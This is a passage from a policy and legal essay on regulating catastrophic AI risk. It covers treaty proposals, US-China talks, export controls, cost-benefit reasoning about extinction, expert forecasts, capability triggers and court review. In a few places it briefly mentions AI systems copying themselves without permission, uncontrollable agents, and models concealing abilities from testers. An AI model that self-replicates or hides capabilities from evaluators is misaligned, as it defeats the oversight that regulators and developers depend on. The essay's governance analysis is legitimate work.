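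The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects superintelligence to kill everyone unless governments stop its development, published a stricter draft in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The coalition would also forbid other research that could lead to superintelligence. To verify compliance, states would move all but small groups of advanced chips into monitored facilities and check what the chips were doing. Responses to a violation would range from trade restrictions to sabotage and military action against the hardware.

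These sanctions are large enough to outweigh almost any gain, which solves the problem of small fines. But a threat to bomb a data centre in a nuclear-armed country would either not be believed or risk a war that might itself be catastrophic. Research is also harder to verify than chips, since a better training method can exist in a few people's heads. The institute concedes that better methods could undermine the agreement and that governments lack the political will to adopt it.

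The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent scientists, politicians and others signed in September 2025, is less specific. It asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used to do. Possible examples include giving AI control of nuclear weapons and letting systems copy themselves without permission. States may find it easier to agree on a few prohibitions than on a general halt, because they would give up less. The call asks for strong enforcement but leaves governments to design it, and some prohibitions are much easier to check than others. An inspector might notice a banned data centre but would struggle to prove that no AI system advises a general on nuclear strikes.

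### What states had agreed by December 2026

Petit and De Cooman preferred international organisations for existernalities but expected deadlock, and so far they have mostly been right. The furthest-reaching treaty on AI in general is the framework convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. The convention opened for signature in September 2024, and countries outside Europe may also join it. Each party must have a way to assess and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must consider whether to ban particular uses. States may choose how far to apply the convention's obligations to private companies and how far to use other measures. The convention excludes national defence, and it exempts much research and any activities that protect national security. It relies on states' reports to one another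 rather than penalties. It could support better national laws, but it was not designed to stop a dangerous training run.

Talks on autonomous weapons are more ambitious and slower. They are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines and ban blinding lasers. On 21 November 2026, its members gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument. The experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The month before, 163 states had called for negotiations, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

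Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) adds that some formal sessions were cancelled because Russia objected to the procedure, and that some observers want states to prepare for talks elsewhere. Supporters of a landmine ban took that route, and the resulting 1997 treaty is strong, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it.

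US President Trump and Chinese President Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that officials held the first session in September as part of trade talks. When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to set up a channel to warn each other about AI incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents would justify its use or what each side would disclose.

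A warning channel between the United States and China depends on domestic law. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for notifying each other. The United States still has no national requirement that AI companies report such incidents.

The talks widened in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). On 20 November, after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human involved. This goes beyond Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden, which covered only the decision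 to use nuclear weapons. But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

Trump and Xi differ on wider international rules. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump promised to oppose any international regulation that would "control and stifle" AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. China wants the UN to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the dialogue's next session. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced the session's results, though The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported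 that Trump and Xi were days away from their fourth meeting of the year.

The dialogue includes no inspections or penalties, so it could not by itself restrain two states that each gain from unsafe development. It could still be very useful if both states already have more to lose than to gain from such development and do not yet realise it. Bessent has suggested discussing uncontrollable agents and the spread of biological and cyber weapons to non-state groups. The two governments' interests largely coincide on those subjects, because neither benefits if a terrorist obtains a pathogen.

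### When one market sets the rules for others

A government with a large market may be able to regulate foreign companies without a treaty. Companies that want European customers follow European rules, and often apply them everywhere because running two systems would cost more than running one. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. The AI Act's duties apply to any company that sells a general-purpose model in the European Union, wherever it has its headquarters. A developer is unlikely to train a separate frontier model for Europe, so tests for dangerous abilities and protection against theft will probably benefit people elsewhere too. The effect is weaker for safeguards that a developer can switch on by country, such as a filter on what a chatbot may say.

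A developer that moves abroad must still follow these rules if it sells in Europe. Relocating is a more effective way to avoid laws that depend on where a company trains its models, such as a licence requirement for large training runs, but a frontier developer would have to move its staff and chips and secure a power supply in the new location.

Withholding the product is easier. Meta said in 2024 that it would not offer its new multimodal models in the EU because of regulatory uncertainty. Apple held back some AI features there over competition law, though it released most of them the following year. A developer has a financial reason to comply with a market's rules only if complying costs less than losing access to that market. Suppose a developer earns $40bn a year, including $8bn from Europe. It would accept a European rule that cost it $2bn worldwide, but if the rule required a pause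 that cost it $15bn in worldwide sales, it would do better to give up Europe.

If a developer left the European market rather than comply, Europeans would lose the product but remain in danger, because a pandemic that begins with a model sold only in America can still reach them. Conditions on market access therefore work best for requiring precautions that cost little relative to the value of the market, and worst for requiring a long halt to development.

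By restricting supplies, a country can affect developers that sell nothing there. On 16 November 2026, the United States tightened its restrictions on advanced chips to stop Chinese companies from using them through data centres in other countries. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the company has its headquarters in the United States.

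Restricting chip exports is probably any one country's strongest power over foreign AI development, but the American government uses it mainly to stay ahead of China. The Montreal Protocol let any country regain access to trade by accepting its rules, but the chip restrictions offer China no such option. They also give China a reason to make its own chips. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports Bessent as saying that Chinese companies had placed few orders for the best Nvidia chip they may buy while they try to develop replacements. He thinks they are many years behind. An American offer of chips in exchange for inspections would be worth most to China before those replacements are ready.

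## How much proof the law should require before acting

In the two-state example, a government that put the added chance of disaster at 2% held back, while one that put it at 1% went ahead. Nobody can estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction that precisely. Legislatures therefore have to decide how strong the evidence must be before they restrict a technology, even though they might not get conclusive evidence of the worst dangers until the disaster happens.

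### The error-cost argument

Petit and De Cooman use statistical terms for the two mistakes a legislature can make about an existential risk. A type I error is a false alarm, in which the law remedies a risk that was never serious. A type II error is a failure to remedy a serious one. A false alarm may cost a great deal, but people can usually repeal a needless law. After an extinction, nobody is left to correct the mistake. Petit and De Cooman conclude that this "excuses any and every type I error", so they dismiss objections to the cost of a prohibition.

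Elsewhere in the same paper they are much less forgiving of false alarms. They criticise the countries that abandoned nuclear power after Fukushima, and they worry that fear of such knee-jerk reactions tempts lawmakers to regulate rare, extreme events in advance. They call preparing for "black swans" a waste of time and resources, using Nassim Taleb's term for an event of extreme impact that nobody expected but that seems explicable afterwards. Yet they also describe existernalities, the existential class in their scheme, as black swans, and want the law to deal with them beforehand.

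The warning about knee-jerk regulation is fairly easy to reconcile with the error-cost argument, because a nuclear accident or an airliner crash is not terminal, but the warning about black swans is harder to reconcile. Petit and De Cooman report Taleb's view that people concentrate on the details of the last disaster and miss the general lesson. The 2004 tsunami alerted the world to undersea earthquakes, but some people did not see the danger to nuclear plants until 2011. A legislature could apply the general lesson by giving an authority the power to halt any dangerous model, without guessing which disaster was coming. A detailed ban aimed at one imagined disaster would be the kind of preparation that Petit and De Cooman call wasteful. This reading makes the paper consistent only if some false alarms are inexcusable after all.

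Petit and De Cooman are also mistaken when they write that the harm from a type II error is always existential, because they define the error as failing to remedy a serious *risk*. If a government ignores a 1% chance of extinction, there is still a 99% chance that everyone survives. Legislators would have to weigh that 1% chance against the cost of prevention, unless extinction is infinitely bad.

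### If the loss were infinite

If a legislature treated extinction as an infinite loss, any probability of extinction above zero would give an infinite expected loss. The legislature would then have to pay any finite price to remove a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction. It would also have to ban spreadsheets if someone described a possible but extremely unlikely way they could cause extinction.

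Treating extinction as an infinite loss also makes it impossible to rank laws by their expected loss. A law that leaves a 10% chance of extinction and a law that leaves a 1% chance have the same infinite expected loss, although the second is obviously better. Almost any law might also raise the risk a little. A ban on advanced AI could move development to a less careful country, or deprive people of a tool that would have stopped an engineered pandemic. The ban would then have both an infinite expected cost and an infinite expected benefit, so the same argument would support both passing and rejecting it. Petit and De Cooman allow for this problem when they write that the cost of a false alarm is "not necessarily" existential.

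One repair is to choose the policy with the lowest total probability of extinction, which is similar to a rule of thumb Nick Bostrom has proposed for existential risks. This rule correctly ranks the 1% chance above the 10% chance, and it counts the dangers that a ban creates. But it would also require accepting permanent poverty for everyone to lower the risk from 1% to 0.9999%. Anyone who rejects that trade-off is treating extinction as a finite loss, however large.

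### An illustration: a finite price

Governments often value safety rules by what people pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10m to prevent one expected death. At $10m each, the lives of eight billion people are worth $80 quadrillion. Removing a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would be worth $80bn, and removing a 1% chance would be worth $800 trillion, or roughly seven years of the world's output.

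The table starts from the one-in-a-million case and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Value of removing the risk |
|---|---|
| One-in-a-million risk, eight billion lives at $10m each | $80bn |
| The risk is one in a billion | $80m |
| The risk is 1% | $800 trillion |
| Each life is worth $1m | $8bn |
| Another 792 billion future people count equally | $8 trillion |

Nobody could pay $800 trillion, which suggests that a price derived from small personal risks is unreliable for large shared ones. The figure for future people depends on an ethical choice about how much to discount their lives. At 3% a year, a rate economists often use for money, a life 100 years from now counts as about a twentieth of a present life, and one 500 years from now as less than a two-millionth.

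The table leaves out the deaths a rule might cause. Suppose a new model would speed up medical research enough to save a million lives a year, and a law delays it by a year. At $10m each, those lives are worth $10 trillion, 125 times the value of removing a one-in-a-million risk. Because both sides of the comparison are lives, the dollar value of a life cancels out. The delay saves more lives than it loses only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than a million in eight billion, or 1 in 8,000. If the 792 billion future people count too, the break-even point falls to 1 in 800,000.

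The benefit of a delay depends on how much it reduces the risk. If nobody improves the safeguards during the delay, it may only move the same danger to the following year. In that case, a million people would still die because of the delay, and it would save no one from extinction.

### Cost-benefit analysis and precaution

Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, defended this sort of calculation in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). He used a deliberately low figure of $600 trillion for the cost of extinction, less than a hundredth of the figure above. At that figure, a physics experiment with a 1 in 10 million chance each year of destroying the Earth would have an expected cost of $60m a year, which one could compare with the value of the research.

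Posner also suggested working backwards when nobody knows the probability. Dividing what a government spends on a danger by the loss it would prevent gives the probability at which that spending makes sense. If a government spent $80m a year to remove the risk of extinction, and valued that loss at $80 quadrillion, it would be acting as though the annual risk were one in a billion. Officials would then have to say whether they believe the probability their budget implies, although the method can't establish the true risk.

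The usual alternative is the precautionary principle. In its strong form, it puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a possible risk and calls for regulation even without evidence that significant harm is likely. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) objects that this gives no guidance, because regulating and doing nothing both carry risks, so the principle forbids both. For example, a law that delays medical research can create risks of its own.

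Three years later he defended a narrower version in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006), which holds that precautions against the worst case make sense when catastrophe is possible. One reason is that people sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected loss from a true catastrophe is. Another is that politicians may delay without good reason when a precaution has immediate costs and much later benefits. Finally, uncertainty differs from risk because nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes. The two papers are compatible, since a legislature can guard against a catastrophe while still counting the dangers its own precautions create.

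The third ground leads some people to ignore probabilities and choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, as Arbel and colleagues would for AI. But the result depends heavily on which outcomes the legislature lists. If it believes that a foreign laboratory could cause extinction even after a domestic ban, the worst outcome is the same with or without the ban, and the rule gives no reason to prefer either. The legislature then has to ask how much less likely the ban makes extinction.

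### Weitzman, Nordhaus and fat tails

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can go badly wrong by cutting off the extremes. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) starts with a rough estimate that doubling greenhouse gases has a 5% chance of eventually causing more than 10°C of warming and a 1% chance of causing more than 20°C. A normal bell curve centred on 3°C, with the same 5% chance of exceeding 10°C, would put the chance of exceeding 20°C at about 1 in 30,000. Weitzman calls a distribution fat-tailed if the probability of more extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially.

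Weitzman thinks fat tails result naturally from ignorance. People use a limited number of past observations to estimate how widely outcomes vary, and those observations include few rare extremes. Uncertainty about the spread makes extreme outcomes more probable than they would be if the spread were known. Weitzman then adds the common assumption that welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. This makes the expected loss infinite, a result he calls the dismal theorem.

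To get a usable answer, he has to limit how bad the worst case can be. In one of his examples, society would give up about 83% of its consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends life. This follows if welfare is −1/*c*, where *c* is consumption and normal consumption is 1, and the catastrophe is as bad as living on a thousandth of normal consumption. Expected welfare is then −(0.995 × 1 + 0.005 × 1,000), or −5.995, which is what people would have with certainty if they consumed 1/5.995, or about 17%, of normal. If the chance were one in a million, they would give up only about 0.1%. Even a bounded catastrophe can therefore dominate the analysis, but how much it does depends on its probability.

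In 2009, Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen dangers whose worst cases might rival climate change, though he did not feel that any of them was nearly as critical. He compared climate change in detail with only two other dangers, asteroids and genetically modified crops. Astronomers know enough about orbits and past impacts to put the chance of a giant asteroid strike very low. Modified crops seem unlikely to overrun wild plants, because natural selection has already tried countless mutations. We have no comparable record or theory to show that the danger from very capable AI is low, so by Weitzman's own test AI looks more like climate change than like asteroids. This is a reason for wider uncertainty, but it is not evidence that disaster is likely.

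William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem's conditions are too narrow to support such a broad conclusion. He first made this argument in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus, 2009) and developed it in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010). His best example is an asteroid that humanity could deflect for $10 trillion. If the loss from a collision is infinite, people should pay even if the chance of a collision is one in 1 followed by a million zeros. Societies tolerate tiny risks that would be ruinously expensive to remove, so he thinks the loss must be finite.

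He also shows that a fat tail alone does not make the expected loss infinite. Suppose welfare is *c*^(1−*α*)/(1−*α*), where a larger *α* means greater aversion to risk, and the probability density near zero consumption is proportional to *c*^*k*, where a smaller *k* means a fatter tail. Their product is proportional to *c*^(*k*+1−*α*), and its integral down to zero consumption is finite only if *k* + 2 is greater than *α*. The expected loss is therefore finite when *α* = 2.5 and *k* = 1.5, but infinite when *α* = 3.5 and *k* = 1.

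His most useful point for lawmakers is that the theorem leaves out policy. If no policy can prevent the very worst asteroid strikes, those strikes should not affect which policy a government chooses, however terrible they are. Likewise, a national licence for AI developers is valuable only for the danger it removes, so the risk from foreign developers beyond its reach does not count in its favour.

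In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) answered the first version of Nordhaus's critique by saying that he cared more about the basic ideas than their mathematical form. If the chance of warming exceeding 10°C were 2% rather than 5%, he would still find it disturbing. He pointed out that Nordhaus's own climate model uses the kind of welfare function that Nordhaus criticised, and that its results favouring gradual emissions cuts depend on guesses about damage at temperatures nobody has experienced. A later paper, *Testing the dismal theorem*, examined estimates from three climate models. Two did not support the theorem, and the third did at low discount rates.

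Nordhaus seems right that the infinite result should not guide policy, and he agrees with Weitzman that analysts must be careful to include extreme outcomes. The theorem still matters for the burden of proof. An analyst who leaves out the worst cases, or sets their probability to zero because it is small and uncertain, should have to explain why.

### Kolt's algorithmic black swans

The legal scholar Noam Kolt applies similar reasoning to AI. He uses the term "algorithmic black swans" for large, hard-to-predict harms from the widespread use of unsafe systems. His examples include crop failures caused by farming software and damage to critical infrastructure or democratic institutions, so the term covers many catastrophes short of extinction that fit badly into Petit and De Cooman's scheme.

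Kolt also draws on Taleb but rejects fatalism. Engineers who study hazards in complex systems can reduce risks they cannot forecast exactly, and officials in public health and finance already prepare for such events. Kolt proposes five principles. Regulators should try to anticipate large-scale harm, use several strategies that are unlikely to fail together, prefer strategies that can expand quickly, and keep testing new ones. They should also give extra weight to the worst outcomes in cost-benefit analysis of AI rules.

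The size of the extra weight can decide the result. If the early release had a 0.3% chance of causing the $500bn accident, the expected harm would be $1.5bn and the $2bn gain would justify the release. Doubling the weight on the accident raises the weighted harm to $3bn and reverses the decision. An agency free to choose the weight could justify almost any decision, so a legislature that adopts this principle should probably fix the weight in the statute.

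### Estimates of the probability

The largest survey of specialists is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), for which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers in late 2023. All had published at leading AI venues, and about 15% of those invited replied. Respondents received different versions of a question about the probability of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% for such an outcome caused by future AI advances, and 10% for one caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. The second event is only one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more probable. Much of the difference must come from the wording or from who answered each version.

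Forecasters with good records on other subjects tend to give lower estimates than AI experts do. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, 169 experts and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records of forecasting world events) tried to persuade one another over several months. The AI experts' median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. When the institute surveyed members of the public, their median for extinction from AI was 2% if they simply gave a percentage, but about 1 in 30 million if they first saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning.

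A follow-up study brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. After eight weeks of discussion, the median probability they gave for an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or permanent collapse, was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics. The groups were closer on a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, with medians of 40% and 30%. The sceptics mostly expected change to come more slowly and thought extinction would require an extraordinary chain of events.

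The forecasters' track records don't settle the dispute. In 2022, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more, but predicting a test score is different from predicting whether a capable system would kill everyone. All these surveys predate the break-ins of 2026, and the answers might be different now.

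The gap between the two groups' estimates matters less to some decisions than it may seem. In the illustration, a year's delay was worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by at least 1 in 8,000. If both groups' figures are treated as chances of extinction, the delay would have to remove about a tenth of the sceptics' 0.12%, but only 1/1,600 of the worried group's 20%. Sceptics could therefore support a cheap rule that clearly reduced the danger, and very worried people could reasonably oppose an expensive one that did not.

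### Triggers tied to capabilities

Instead of a probability of extinction, a law can specify a dangerous ability that testers can measure, such as guiding a novice through the hard steps of making a pathogen or copying itself to another company's servers, and impose duties for any model that has it. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommend that companies use risk estimates to help set such thresholds and then rely mainly on the thresholds, because abilities are easier to measure than risks. The EU's AI Act already partly takes this approach, because its training-size threshold only creates a presumption that a model has "high-impact capabilities".

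Capability triggers also divide the burden of proof sensibly. The regulator would have to show only that a model had the triggering capability. The developer, which knows more about its own safeguards, would then have to show that they were good enough. Anthropic's draft bill puts more of the burden on the government, which would have to prove the danger in court.

Tests also make mistakes, and the error-cost argument is useful for weighing those mistakes once the costs are finite. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 of every 1,000 models are dangerous. An ordinary test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 5% of the safe ones, so it catches nine dangerous models and wrongly flags about 50 safe ones. A stricter test flags 99% of the dangerous models and 20% of the safe ones. On average, it catches another 0.9 dangerous models and wrongly flags about 150 more safe ones.

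If each false alarm costs $1bn, the stricter test costs about $150bn more. It is worth using if a missed model would do $500bn of harm, because it then prevents $450bn, but not if a missed model would do only $100bn. A legislature that fears a catastrophe should therefore accept many false alarms for each dangerous model it catches, but not an unlimited number.

Capability triggers, like the two-stage release rule, work badly if testers miss an ability or a model conceals it. Setting the trigger well below the level that seems dangerous would leave some margin for error but cause more false alarms.

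### How courts review rules made under uncertainty

Whether a regulator can act on such evidence depends partly on what it has to prove. In an ordinary civil case, a plaintiff must show that a claim is more likely than not to be true. If a regulator had to show that a disaster was more likely than not, it could never act on a 1% risk. But it might well be able to show that a 1% risk probably exists.

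American courts have accepted this distinction for decades. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a federal appeals court upheld the Environmental Protection Agency's limits on lead in petrol, although the agency could not prove that lead from cars had already injured people. The statute covered additives that "will endanger" public health. The court held that a danger need not be certain to cause harm, and that a lower probability is enough when the possible harm is greater.

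The Supreme Court set a limit four years later in a case about benzene, a chemical that causes cancer. It struck down a rule that cut permitted workplace exposure from 10 parts per million to 1, because the workplace safety agency had not first shown that workers faced a significant risk at the old level. According to the leading opinion, a one-in-a-billion chance of death clearly would not be significant, but a reasonable person might well consider one in a thousand significant. The opinion did not require scientific certainty, and it let agencies rely on cautious assumptions if reputable science supports them.

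A survey of AI researchers would probably be weak support for a rule under this test, because the answers change so much with the wording of the questions. Evidence that a particular model can help novices make a pathogen would be much stronger. Courts are most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science, as the Supreme Court said in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983). But in 2024 they stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes. They also require clear authority from Congress for rules of great economic importance.

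In *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002), a European court rejected Pfizer's challenge to an EU ban on feeding one of its antibiotics to livestock. The EU had imposed the ban because resistant bacteria might spread to people, although its own scientific committee did not think the evidence justified it. The court said that authorities need not wait until science has fully demonstrated a risk, but may not act on a purely hypothetical one. Such a court might consider extinction by a system that nobody has built hypothetical, but it would not say the same of a dangerous ability that testers have already measured.

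A statute is usually safer from challenge than an agency's rule, because American courts let legislatures regulate business on the basis of reasonable predictions. Laws that restrict speech are the main exception. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's restrictions on selling violent video games to children, partly because the state could not show that the games caused harm. If courts treated a model's output or code as protected speech, some AI safety laws would need much stronger evidence. A legislature could reduce this legal risk by regulating what a model can do, such as break into a computer, rather than what it says.
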